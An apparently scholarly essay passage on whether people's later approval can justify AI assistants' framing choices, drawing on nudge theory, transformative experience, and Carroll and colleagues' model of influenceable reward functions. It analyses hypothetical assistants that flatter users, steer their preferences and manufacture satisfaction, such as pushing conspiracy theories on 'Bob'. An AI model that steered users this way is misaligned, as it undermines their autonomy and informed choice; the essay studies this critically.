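Sugden doubts that such contentment is as settled as Sunstein assumes. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation but, shortly before it, reads a medical website that uses the opposite frame. He may now wish he had refused. In Sugden's view, the doctor put Thomas in a context in which he favored the operation, rather than replacing one lasting preference with another. Because his judgment depends on the context, it can't determine which context he should choose in.

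An assistant could make Thomas's judgment look more settled than it is. His doctor has little control over what he reads before surgery. But if Thomas consults the same assistant about everything, it can keep framing the operation the same way, and he may never see the opposite frame.

### How much the test excludes

Sunstein is right that the test excludes some outcomes, as long as there are outcomes that people would dislike however they were presented. But how many it excludes depends on the frames available. When a person has no prior preference, the test permits every outcome that she would choose and afterwards approve of under at least one available frame, and excludes the rest. Each frame that an assistant discovers can add outcomes to the permitted set but can't remove any, so, as with Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, it can make the test laxer but never stricter.

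Suppose an exchange sells 47 plans, and a company earns a commission of $1 on one plan, $2 on another, and so on up to $47. Suppose also that the plans a user could come to like are a random selection from the 47.

| Frames the assistant controls | Plans she could come to like | Plans the test excludes | Highest permitted commission, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default | 3 | 44 | $36 |
| The default, order, wording and questions | 12 | 35 | $44 |
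| All of these, tailored to her | 40 | 7 | $47 |

In the last row, the test still excludes seven plans but costs the company almost nothing. Real assistants may be much less capable than this. Still, the readers in Salvi and colleagues' study were about as satisfied with the persuasive assistant as with the neutral one.

The test protects people mainly from harms they notice, which a defender could say include the outcomes that matter most. A diabetic whose plan doesn't cover insulin will probably be unhappy with it whatever the assistant says. But a healthy user who pays $1,800 a year for extra cover may never find out that she didn't need it, and may feel well looked after. Another assistant could use the same frames to make people content with plans that do suit them, and both assistants would pass the test.

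Sunstein quotes the last lines of *1984*, in which Orwell's defeated hero has come to love Big Brother, and grants that approval may not be entirely comforting when choice architects have altered people's preferences. He still considers such approval highly relevant to subjective welfare. It may well be, since most views count being content as part of a good life. But if Mary would be equally content with Bronze and Gold, her contentment isn't evidence that one is better for her than the other.

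### Preferences recorded in advance

Edna's wish to join the pension plan is good evidence because the default can't have caused it. Suppose insurance customers state on a form, before they have any contact with the assistant, whether they would pay more each month to avoid a large bill. 80% of those who are better off with Gold say yes, compared with 20% of those who are better off with Bronze. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of Gold. If every customer later accepts whatever the assistant ticks, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the ratio for the earlier yes is still 4.

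The preference has to be on record before the influence begins. Sunstein can stipulate that Edna wanted the pension all along, but a real university would have to ask her. If it asked after enrolling her, she might sincerely say she had always meant to join, even if she hadn't. People in the choice-blindness experiments argued just as sincerely for answers they had never given.

An early record has limits too. Sugden thinks "antecedent preference" is the wrong concept, because what matters is whether a preference is stable across contexts, and an old preference may not be. The form in the example is also a frame, since fewer customers would probably say yes if it asked whether they would give up $1,800 a year for extra cover. The assistant can't later influence the recorded answers, but whoever wrote the form could have influenced them.

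Goals also tend to be vaguer than a destination on a GPS. If the woman writes in advance that she wants "something safe", the assistant can truthfully call either plan safe. A more precise description would leave the assistant less room to choose an interpretation.

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons. In Sunstein's example, Jonathan liked talking on his phone while driving, until vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone does it. Hardly anyone would insist on his earlier preference, but that is because phoning while driving is dangerous, which we know independently of what Jonathan now thinks.

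### Hausman's rules of thumb

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, would drop the test. He had earlier disputed that Thaler and Sunstein's position commits them to an inner rational agent, but he now agrees with Infante and colleagues that it does. He also thinks that Sunstein, in his second sentence about the lodestar, retracts the first. He welcomes this retraction because it makes approval only evidence of welfare. But if approval isn't decisive, something else has to justify the nudge.

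Hausman proposes relying on ordinary generalisations about what is good for people, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse, that it is good to be healthier, and that mousse has no other important advantage over fruit. A policymaker can't know what is best for a particular diner, but she can expect that making fruit more prominent will help many people and do little harm, because anyone who wants the mousse can take it. Similarly, painting "Look right" on London streets is justified because it prevents accidents, and nobody has to reconstruct a pedestrian's latent preferences to justify it.

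A general rule states its value judgment openly, where people can dispute it, but it works best where nearly everyone has the same interest. "Don't pay more for the same cover" is a good rule of thumb for insurance, but "choose Gold" isn't, because the better plan depends on a person's health, savings and attitude to risk. General rules help least in such cases, which are also where an assistant's advice would be most useful.

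Hausman's argument also relies on nudges being weak, so that a bad rule does little damage. If an assistant tries many frames and keeps the most effective ones, its nudges may not be weak. Hausman thinks his generalisations would be a questionable basis for coercion, and they look more questionable as the steering gets stronger, even if every option formally stays open.

### Preferences that people learn

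Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, keep the idea that nudges should satisfy people's preferences, but want those preferences to be formed in a better way. They reject Paul and Sunstein's proposal, in a paper on transformative experiences, that a nudge is acceptable if people assent to it afterwards. They worry that a nudge may introduce a bias where there was none. For example, two researchers suggested smaller plates to counter a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and argued that customers were just as satisfied. But people may also take plate size as a sign of how much it is normal to eat. In that case, the small plate makes them conform to a norm, and measuring their satisfaction would not detect this.

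Fabian and Dold call a preference agentic when a person has formed it through a repeated cycle of learning. She acts on an idea of who she would like to be, gets feedback from her own feelings and from other people, reflects on it, adjusts, and tries again. In their example, someone who wants to be an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She loves the course but keeps skipping gymnastics. If skipping it depresses her, the goal may be right for her, and she may need a different sport, such as swimming. If she doesn't mind, a research job on the ground may suit her better. After many rounds, her choices feel about as good as she expected, and she makes them without much thought.

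They list seven signs of an agentic preference:

- It has been through this kind of learning.
- It serves some higher-level goal.
- It fits a coherent identity.
- Acting on it rarely brings surprise or regret.
- The person chooses the same way repeatedly.
- She does so automatically.
- She needs little willpower to do it.

A policymaker doesn't have to find all seven. Taste in music is likely to qualify, but a school-leaver's choice of degree isn't. A preference between health plans probably wouldn't qualify either, because people choose only once a year and luck obscures whether they chose well, though a long-standing dislike of surprise bills might.

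Fabian and Dold want the choice architect to establish what people prefer, and that a bias interferes with it, before introducing a nudge. If people feel bad after choosing without the nudge, that is some evidence of a bias, but not proof. The architect could also ask for assent beforehand. A gym, for instance, could show members evidence that they would use the stairs more if the steps looked and sounded like piano keys, and then ask them to agree to the change. In a larger group, the architect could survey a representative sample, though Fabian and Dold think a simple majority would be too low a bar. These steps demand more of the architect than ordinary nudging does, which Fabian and Dold consider reasonable when the aim is to steer people.

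### An assistant that takes part in the learning

Fabian and Dold claim that a nudge changes only what people choose, and that their agentic preferences stay independent of it. This is plausible when a cafeteria moves its sweets, because most customers formed their eating habits elsewhere. It is less plausible when the frame-setter has helped people learn what they prefer, a case Fabian and Dold don't discuss.

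Suppose the would-be astronaut talks everything over with an assistant that suggested gymnastics and never mentioned swimming. When she skips training, she may conclude that the goal matters to her if the assistant asks whether she is disappointed in herself, or that it doesn't if the assistant asks whether she is relieved. The assistant also provides some of the social feedback. Fabian and Dold cite research showing that people give more weight to appraisals from those they value, and over time move towards groups that affirm them accurately. An assistant that flatters her could affirm her every day, whether or not its appraisals are accurate.

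The preference she ends up with could show all seven signs. It could be habitual, coherent and free of regret, partly because the assistant shaped what she expected as well as what she chose. As with the aspirations in Dalton and Ghosal's example, her settled preference shows that her learning has stabilized, but learning with a different assistant might have led to a different preference.

But the assistant doesn't control all the feedback. If mathematics bores her, the assistant's questions won't make years of it enjoyable. Friends, teachers and exam results will also show her where she is wrong. Fabian and Dold assume, too, that innate aptitudes and dispositions limit which goals can suit her. Her preferences are therefore likely to be more independent of the assistant where she feels the results quickly herself, as with music or food, than where results come late or depend on luck, as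 with insurance and careers.

Researchers could measure how much an assistant shapes what people want by giving similar people different assistants, or none, for a year or more and then comparing their preferences. A single user can't run that comparison on herself. Her closest substitute is to look at preferences she formed before she started using the assistant, and someone who has used one since childhood may have few of those.

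## Can later approval count when the frame has changed what a person wants?

Later approval can count in such cases, but it often supports less than it seems to. A mother's delight in her adopted child is good evidence that parenthood suits her, but weak evidence that she is better off than she would have been without children, because she might have been just as happy with that life. If an AI system changed her values directly, through months of persuasion, her approval may show only that the persuasion worked.

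### Choices that change the chooser

In the insurance example, a tick can change which plan the woman takes without changing what she cares about. She wants low premiums and no frightening bills, whichever plan she has. Other choices lead to experiences that change what a person cares about, and so change the values they later use to judge the choice.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of deciding whether to adopt a child. He has close friends and helps run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and he prefers that life to a parent's. But he knows that if he adopted, he would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. Joining the police is a less dramatic example. Recruits who value self-direction nearly always become more conformist.

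The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like parenthood transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they change a person in two ways. She learns what the experience is like, which she couldn't have known without it, and her core preferences and goals change. Her opinion of parenthood was therefore ill-informed before she had a child and is partly a product of parenthood afterward, so neither is clearly a reliable guide to whether she should have become a parent.

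Temporary changes in preference are easier to deal with. At 1 p.m. Pettigrew would most like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on at all than spend half an hour there. Once he has logged on, he wants the half hour. By 1:31 his original preferences have returned. If a platform asked him for a rating at 1:05, he would give approval that he would withdraw by 1:31, so it should wait until he has logged off. Waiting doesn't help with parenthood, because the old values may never come back.

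### Happy with either life

Suppose Nora, whose life resembles Pettigrew's, asks an assistant whether to adopt a child. The assistant could start by asking what she would most regret missing, or by asking what she would have to give up. The first question would lead her to adopt, and the second would lead her not to. If she would be happy with her decision in both cases, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence about which choice is better for her. The same is true of Mary's contentment with whichever health plan was her default.

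For this reason, Paul and Sunstein's *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) concludes that the as-judged-by-themselves test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, as does a working-paper version, *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (2024). The problem is more fundamental for Nora than for Mary, because Mary could at least compare the two plans by their costs, while Nora's standards of comparison depend on which life she has led.

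Paul and Sunstein think welfarist criteria might settle such cases instead, but they see serious questions about incommensurability. There may be no common measure for comparing the love of a child with the value of old friendships and the evening club.

Fabian and Dold criticised an earlier version of Paul and Sunstein's work for accepting any nudge that people assent to afterwards. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 2025 article. If later assent were enough, both of the assistant's opening questions would be acceptable, and nobody could say which served Nora better. Paul and Sunstein regard this indeterminacy as a problem. Pettigrew also cites their earlier manuscript as an objection to the test rather than a defence of it.

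Nora could ask people who have already adopted. They can tell her a lot about what parenthood is like, but their values have changed in the way hers would, so their enthusiasm has the same limitation as her own later approval.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

A deeper preference that stays the same throughout could settle the conflict between a person's earlier and later preferences. A woman who likes rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may always have preferred whatever gave her the most physical pleasure. Pettigrew doubts that any such preference explains the change in a new parent. Asking which preferences a person wants to have does not resolve the conflict, because Nora now wants to have her childless preferences, and as a mother she would probably want to have a mother's.

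Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a group of successive selves, each with a utility function that records how much that self values each outcome. For each outcome, the person takes a weighted average of the utilities of her past self, her present self and the future self who would live with that outcome. Her present self then picks the outcome with the highest average.

Here are some made-up values for Nora, out of 10.

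| Nora's self | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 7 |
| Present | 4 | 7 |
| Future, if she adopts | 9 | 3 |
| Future, if she doesn't | 4 | 7 |

Each future self prefers the life she has, so Nora would approve of either decision. She scores adoption as a weighted average of the 2, the 4 and the 9, and not adopting as a weighted average of three 7s, which is 7 whatever the weights.

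| Weights (past, present, future) | Adopting | Not adopting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Not adopting |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | Not adopting |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 | Not adopting |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.0 | Adopting |
| 0, 0, 1 | 9.0 | 7.0 | Adopting |

If the past self's weight stays at 0.1, adoption scores higher once the future self's weight exceeds 0.64. The calculation also assumes that a 9 means the same to a mother as to a childless woman, so Paul and Sunstein's worry about a common measure still applies.

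Pettigrew offers some guidance on the weights in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He must give some weight to his future selves, because the decision affects them, and to his past selves if he owes them gratitude for their sacrifices. Perhaps he may give his present self a little extra. He accepts that this leaves a lot of room, so it can be rational either to adopt without currently wanting to or not to adopt.

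Because the weights can vary so much, it matters who sets them. An adoption agency that ran the assistant could give Nora's future self a weight of 0.7 and call the result a fair compromise among her selves. Nora has a much better claim to set the weights, but she may favour her present self, and as a mother she may later think her future self deserved more weight. She could name a range of weights before the assistant frames the question, and trust the result only if it holds across the range. If she gives her future self between 0.4 and 0.6, the result is that she shouldn't adopt, but if her range extends to 0.7, the method gives no clear answer.

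Averaging also gives an assistant less to gain from manufacturing satisfaction. Suppose constant praise for her parenting would raise the future mother's score from 9 to 9.5. With a weight of 0.6 on the future self, adoption would score 7.1 and win. With a weight of 0.4, even a perfect 10 would bring it only to 6.2. But averaging doesn't distinguish a mother's love for her child from the effect of the praise, unless whoever sets the weights considers where the values came from.

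### Judging how the values came about

Pettigrew gives an example in which the origin of the values clearly matters. He imagines being dead set against adopting a child, until his government steers him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. A few months later, he loves the child, and when the government reveals what it did, he says he is glad it did. The steering passes the as-judged-by-themselves test, even with full disclosure, but it seems incompatible with his autonomy.

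Many philosophers say that a preference is autonomous if the person would endorse it on reflection. Pettigrew asks when the person has to endorse it. If they have to endorse it while they have it, an addict's preferences can count as autonomous. If they have to endorse it beforehand, the preferences of many people who have been through a transformative experience don't count, because their earlier selves wouldn't have endorsed them.

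On a historical account, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how it developed. In the philosopher John Christman's original version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. This test rightly rules out the government's campaign, because Pettigrew would surely have resisted if he had noticed the subliminal messages. Christman later asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she acquired it. The campaign might pass that test, since a loving father may not feel alienated from his love however it began.

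In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues similarly argue that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that subliminal influence is wrong because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

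These accounts are harder to apply when the system also shapes how people judge the way their values changed. Suppose that 90% of people whose values changed through honest discussion accept how it happened, compared with 30% of those whose values changed through manipulation. Acceptance is then three times as likely after honest discussion as after manipulation, a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose the assistant has spent a year telling its users that a true friend pushes people towards what is good for them. If this raises the figures to 95% and 85%, the ratio falls to 1.1, and acceptance is only weak evidence that the discussion was honest.

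Christman anticipated part of this problem by requiring that nothing had undermined the person's capacity to reflect on how her desire developed. The condition is sensible, but her own report can't show that she meets it, because she might sincerely report that her reflection was sound even if the assistant had distorted it. To check, an outsider would have to find out what the assistant had said to her.

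It may also help to ask about the process separately from its result. An interviewer could ask Nora whether she would accept the same methods if a company had used them to talk her out of having children. She might answer that she is very glad to have her daughter but that nobody had any right to manipulate her into having a child. Many people could probably hold both opinions, and asking only whether she is happy with what happened would miss the second.

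### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem in terms of the AI system's objective. In one example, Alice's assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Alice endorses this influence afterward, although she might have been horrified by it beforehand.

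The standard model of an agent that acts over time is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule of change becomes

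T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times. Someone then has to decide whose scores the AI should maximise.

In their simplest case, one person, Bob, has two possible cognitive states. At each step, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores each showing −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing +100. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The table compares four of the paper's eight notions of alignment over three steps, with the natural Bob's score for the AI doing nothing set to 0.

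| Notion | Whose scores count | Score for showing conspiracies every time | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | 300 | Shows them |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | −300 | Nothing |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, each with a veto | −300 and 300 | Nothing |

The final reward objective has the AI maximize later approval. It does worst in this example because it lets the AI ignore Bob's earlier objections. The AI would show him conspiracy theories even if there were only one step. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training language models on people's retrospective comparisons of answers.

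Real-time reward resembles the objective of a recommender that maximises clicks. It counts each moment as Bob experiences it, which can seem more respectful of him, but the single −100 matters less and less as time goes on. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a permanent change raises a person's average score above anything possible without it, a long enough planning horizon makes the change worthwhile under this objective, however much the original person dislikes it.

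Maximising initial reward protects Bob only if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will make him one again if he recovers. Serving a person's initial values can also change those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him to become a poet. Becoming one turns him against it, but the AI keeps him writing poetry.

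ParetoUD ("unambiguous desirability") accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as the AI doing nothing. If some policies are better than doing nothing by every version's standards, it picks one that no other acceptable policy improves on for all of them. This makes it very safe. The natural Bob would veto any policy that showed him conspiracy theories, and Nora's present self would veto adoption.

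The remaining four notions have similar faults. The first uses the values the person would have had without the AI, and the second forbids the AI to alter the course of those values. The first can still lead to bad influence, and neither leaves room for helping people improve on the values they would have had anyway. The third counts only the next step, so it rewards clickbait that pleases people now and disappoints them later. The fourth uses whichever values somebody has declared correct, so its results depend on who declares them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

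The deliberately small examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows how people score everything and how they change. The difficulty remains even with that knowledge, so better data alone won't remove it. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

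They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. If the example is piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and a boy hates the lessons at first but later loves them, most people would want the lessons to go ahead. The scores are the same in both cases, so whatever makes one change acceptable and the other not must depend on facts about the change that the scores leave out.

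### Limits on influence, and the cost of too many

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to this work. They object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend doing nothing, and they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They would have the AI promote people's well-being within several limits. Three of these matter most here:

- Looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
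- Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- The AI must not be expected to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.

The first limit again relies on later approval, because the person judges after their wants have changed. The converted Bob would pass it, but he would fail the third limit, assuming the conspiracy theories are false. This is a good reason to have more than one limit.

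Nora's case is harder for this approach. Adoption could change her values greatly without giving her any false beliefs, and she would approve afterwards, so only the second limit is likely to restrict the assistant. If that limit is strict, it might stop the assistant from discussing adoption with her at all. If it is lax, it would allow covert steering, because it depends on how far her values move and not on how the assistant moved them. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the limit or the baseline, though they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational AI.

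Too much caution can also do harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a changing society in which assistants learn people's values from their past behaviour and then pull them back towards those values. In the simulation, people find it harder to adjust when the pull is stronger and less adaptable, and whole groups can get stuck with values that no longer serve them. In Pettigrew's terms, an assistant that relies only on a person's past gives her future selves no weight.

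Their model also contains what they call trust traps. How often a person uses the assistant depends only on how closely its estimate of her values matches her actual values. With the model's constants set to 1 for illustration, she uses it 99% of the time when the mismatch is 0.1. But if her values are 1.5 away from those that suit her circumstances, she gets only about a tenth of the possible benefit. She would seem to be a loyal and satisfied user throughout. The model makes the large assumption that each social environment has a best set of values, but it shows how a person and her assistant can keep agreeing while both are wrong.

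### Changes that later approval can support

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, gave a classifier rules for separating distorted values from legitimate change. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it as distortion if a user thoughtfully integrated the assistant's perspective and felt that the new view was authentically hers, or if the assistant corrected a factual misunderstanding and the user's values adjusted naturally. The first rule relies on the user's feeling of authenticity, which a skilled persuader might also produce. The second is safer because other people can check the fact.

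If Nora opposed adopting because she thought the evening club would close without her, and the assistant correctly told her that two volunteers were ready to take over, she had a good reason to change her mind, and her later approval adds support. That support is weaker if the assistant corrected only the errors that discouraged adoption and left those that favoured it.

Independent experience can also give approval a sound basis. The assistant may have suggested adoption, but it doesn't control what the child is like or how Nora feels while caring for the child. She could have found parenthood miserable, as some parents do. But if an assistant gradually persuades a user that talking to it is better than seeing his friends, it provides both the experience and much of the commentary he uses to judge that experience. His approval then shows little more than that he has come to like talking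 to the assistant.

Choices alone often can't distinguish these cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that when people's moral judgments shift gradually, they may be working out their preferences, in which case an AI system should take the shift into account. Deciding whether to do so requires understanding what caused the change. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the more a system shapes people's preferences, the greater the need for reflective endorsement, for changes that people can reverse, and for measures of well-being that don't depend on those preferences. For the user who has stopped seeing his friends, such measures might include his sleep and his health.

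Even in the best cases, approval supports some claims better than others. Suppose 90% of parents who are suited to adoption say they are glad they adopted, and 45% of those who aren't suited to it say the same. Nora's gladness then supports the claim that adoption suits her with a likelihood ratio of 2. But if she would have been equally glad either way, the ratio is still 1 for the claim that adopting was better for her than staying childless.

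## Could a well-meaning assistant work out which frame serves its user?

A well-meaning assistant could rule out plainly bad options, but it often couldn't tell from a user's choices which of two reasonable options to put first. Her choices depend on the frame, so the assistant would need to know which frames lead her into mistakes. It would have to learn this from something other than the choices it influences, and every available source involves a judgment about what is good for her.

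### Choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein proposed choice engines, tools meant to help people choose well while leaving them free to choose otherwise. He developed the idea in *Brave new world?* (2025) and *Liberal AI* (2026). A choice engine asks people about themselves and their preferences, then recommends one or more options. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and has at least eight hours of battery life.

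Sunstein's main reason is that people differ, so a nudge that treats everyone alike can help some and hurt others. He cites evidence that calorie labels have less effect on people with self-control problems. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some would pay not to receive them. A choice engine could give each person only the help she needs, whether that is missing information or a correction for present bias, the tendency to give the future too little weight. In one study he cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price, even after discounting. A choice engine could show such a buyer that spending $800 more on a car now would save her $8,000 over ten years, while leaving her free to buy the cheaper one.

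Sunstein also warns of three dangers. An engine that knows only a few facts about each user, such as age and income, may give everyone much the same advice. It may be biased, since language models show some human biases. Its designers may want to exploit users rather than help them. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten tactics, including using a decoy and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. He wants legal safeguards against such uses, and suggests restrictions on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

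An assistant with good intentions would not exploit its user, but it could still choose the wrong frame. Sunstein concedes that identifying the right retirement plan for a risk-averse fifty-year-old man with two children and an income of $150,000 might be daunting, though an engine could at least rule out many plans. He also writes that present bias "has to be demonstrated, not simply asserted". The evidence about car buyers conflicts, and some studies find that they pay close attention to fuel economy. If those studies are right, an engine that corrected for present bias might push a buyer away from a car she had good reasons to want.

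*Brave New Nudge*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, attacks the standard behind such corrections. The engine is supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free from bias. But someone has to decide whether a late-night snack is a failure of self-control or a pleasure worth having, and the essay argues that the engine will end up deciding. The user may then gradually adopt the engine's standard, until after some years its recommendations match what she wants and every measure of satisfaction looks good.

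Cosmos Institute also argues, following the philosopher John Stuart Mill, that people develop judgment by making choices, so someone who has followed good recommendations for ten years may no longer be able to tell when to reject one. The essay cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams without it. The study is weak evidence about insurance, because people choose insurance once a year and learn little from doing so. The objection about bias is harder to answer, because it applies even when the engine's facts are all correct. Letting users state their own criteria helps when they are choosing a laptop, but few people could list their own biases.

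*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats nudging as a smaller version of the problems that arise when people rely on AI agents, where some of those problems are easier to diagnose. Economists who study nudges have worked out fairly precisely what a frame-setter would need to know.

### Working backwards from framed choices

Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, start with a person who has a stable ranking of her options by how well each serves her. They call this her welfare preference and write it ≽. Nobody else can see it. A frame f may distort it, so that her choices follow a different ranking,

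d(≽, f).

The function d is a theory of how she makes mistakes. The frame-setter knows d, observes her choices under one or more frames, and works out which welfare preferences could have produced them.

One frame counts as better than another only if it leads to choices at least as good under every welfare preference that still fits the data. The best frame meets this test against every other frame. Benkert and Netzer assume that for every welfare preference there is some frame that doesn't distort it, so a good frame always exists and the only difficulty is finding it.

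They prove that enough data will reveal the best frame if and only if no welfare preference other than the person's own would produce the same choices under every frame. If two preferences produce the same choices under every frame, a frame that serves a person with one will mislead a person with the other, and the frame-setter can't tell which person it is dealing with.

Suppose the exchange sells four plans, and the woman's welfare preference ranks them Gold, Bronze, Silver, Platinum. In Benkert and Netzer's model of satisficing, she is content with either of her top two and takes whichever she sees first. If the assistant lists Bronze before Gold, she mistakenly takes Bronze. The assistant can try all 24 orders and vary which plans are available, and it will learn that she takes Gold or Bronze over the other two, and Silver over Platinum. But between Gold and Bronze she always takes the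 one listed first, exactly as she would if Bronze were the better plan for her, so no amount of data on her choices can show the assistant which of the two to list first.

The same problem arises with two options if she always takes the default. Both models have what Benkert and Netzer call the frame-cancellation property:

d(d(≽, f₁), f₂) = d(≽, f₂).

If we mistook her choices under f₁ for her welfare preference and used them to predict her choices under f₂, the equation means that our prediction would still be right, so we would never discover the mistake. Her behaviour under each frame matches that of someone whom the frame serves perfectly. When this property holds, we can never tell from the data that one frame is worse than another.

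### A case that works

The assistant can succeed if she chooses in a slightly different way. In Benkert and Netzer's model of limited search, she sees two plans on the first screen and takes the better one. She looks at the second screen only if neither plan on the first is available. The assistant tries two different first screens:

| Plans on the first screen | What her choices reveal |
|---|---|
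| Bronze and Silver | Bronze is better than Silver, and Gold is better than Platinum |
| Bronze and Platinum | Bronze is better than Platinum, and Gold is better than Silver |

So Gold and Bronze are both better for her than Silver and Platinum. The assistant should put Gold and Bronze on the first screen and let her choose between them. It doesn't have to know which is better. Of the 24 possible rankings, six fit her choices under the first arrangement and four fit her choices under both. All four have Gold and Bronze as the top two.

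The satisficer and the limited searcher can make the same choice. When Bronze comes first and Gold comes later, both take Bronze, the satisficer because it is good enough and the limited searcher because she never sees Gold. To tell them apart, the assistant needs evidence about how they decide. Benkert and Netzer suggest eye-tracking or browsing records, and an assistant that logs what its users open would already have some of this evidence.

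### How much data, and which theory of mistakes

In the limited-search model, two frames are almost always enough to find the best frame. The assistant may need three only when the first screen holds exactly half the options and that half is an odd number, such as three plans out of six.

Even this takes the woman in the example four years if she enrols once a year, because she has to choose twice under each arrangement, once with the first-screen plans unavailable. Her health may change in the meantime.

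Other ways of choosing can require far more data. Benkert and Netzer prove that with m options, the frame-setter may have to observe her under as many as m! − 1 frames, even when her welfare preference is discoverable in principle. That is 23 frames for four plans and 3,628,799 for ten. To prove that this limit can't be lowered, they constructed a worst case in which each frame can only confirm or exclude one particular ranking. Real people are probably easier to learn about.

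A more serious difficulty is that the assistant may not know d. Suppose the woman picks Bronze when she sees monthly prices and Gold when she sees yearly ones. On one theory, yearly prices help her see the true cost and monthly prices mislead her, so Gold is better for her. On another, the yearly totals alarm her and the monthly prices let her think clearly, so Bronze is better. Both theories fit her choices under both frames, and watching her longer won't show which is right. Benkert and Netzer give an abstract example with the same structure.

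The assistant can't avoid the problem by doing without a theory. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion needs none, but it can't rank two frames that lead to different choices. The assistant could instead start with a probability for each possible welfare preference, which Benkert and Netzer mention as a possible extension. It could then estimate which frame is most likely to help, but it would also need a basis for the starting probabilities.

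### Rules for choosing one default for many people

An assistant that sets one default for everybody doesn't need each user's full ranking. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, takes the aim to be that as many people as possible end up with the option they prefer. The right default then depends on what the frame-dependent choosers prefer, because it doesn't change which option anyone else gets. (If opting out takes real effort, the consistent choosers' preferences count too, because a bad default puts them to that trouble.)

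Thaler and Sunstein once suggested choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. Goldin tests this rule on a sandwich shop that gives each customer a free apple or orange. Because space is tight, one basket has to stand closer to the till. Suppose 80% of customers take apples when apples are in front, and 40% take apples when oranges are in front. Then 20% reject the apples and 40% reject the oranges, so the rule favours apples. But everyone who rejects the fruit in front is a consistent chooser. The other 40% of customers take whatever is in front, and all of them might prefer oranges.

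Thaler and Sunstein also suggested following the majority if most people choose the same option under either frame. Suppose 80% of customers take apples when apples are in front, and 60% still do when oranges are. The rule again favours apples. But the 60% are consistent choosers too, and the rule ignores the preferences of the 20% who follow the display. Goldin shows that whenever this rule applies, it gives the same result as the rule of fewest opt-outs. Both follow what most consistent choosers prefer.

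That would be reasonable if the two groups had similar preferences, but often they probably don't. Experience, education and income seem to affect how easily a default sways people, and they also affect what people want from insurance or a pension.

Economists have also looked for revelatory frames, in which people choose what they truly prefer. The shop could hide both baskets and ask each customer which fruit she wants. An employer could give some staff a financial counsellor and see which savings plan they pick. But a revelatory frame shows the preferences of everyone combined. In one of Goldin's examples, two thirds of customers are consistent, and 70% of these prefer apples, compared with 40% of the frame-dependent customers. Overall, 60% will ask for apples, though oranges are better for most of the customers whom the display affects.

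Goldin gets round this by subtracting the consistent choosers. Suppose the shop assigns 1,000 customers at random to each of three displays:

| Display | Take oranges | Take apples |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges in front | 825 | 175 |
| Apples in front | 525 | 475 |
| Neither in front | 600 | 400 |

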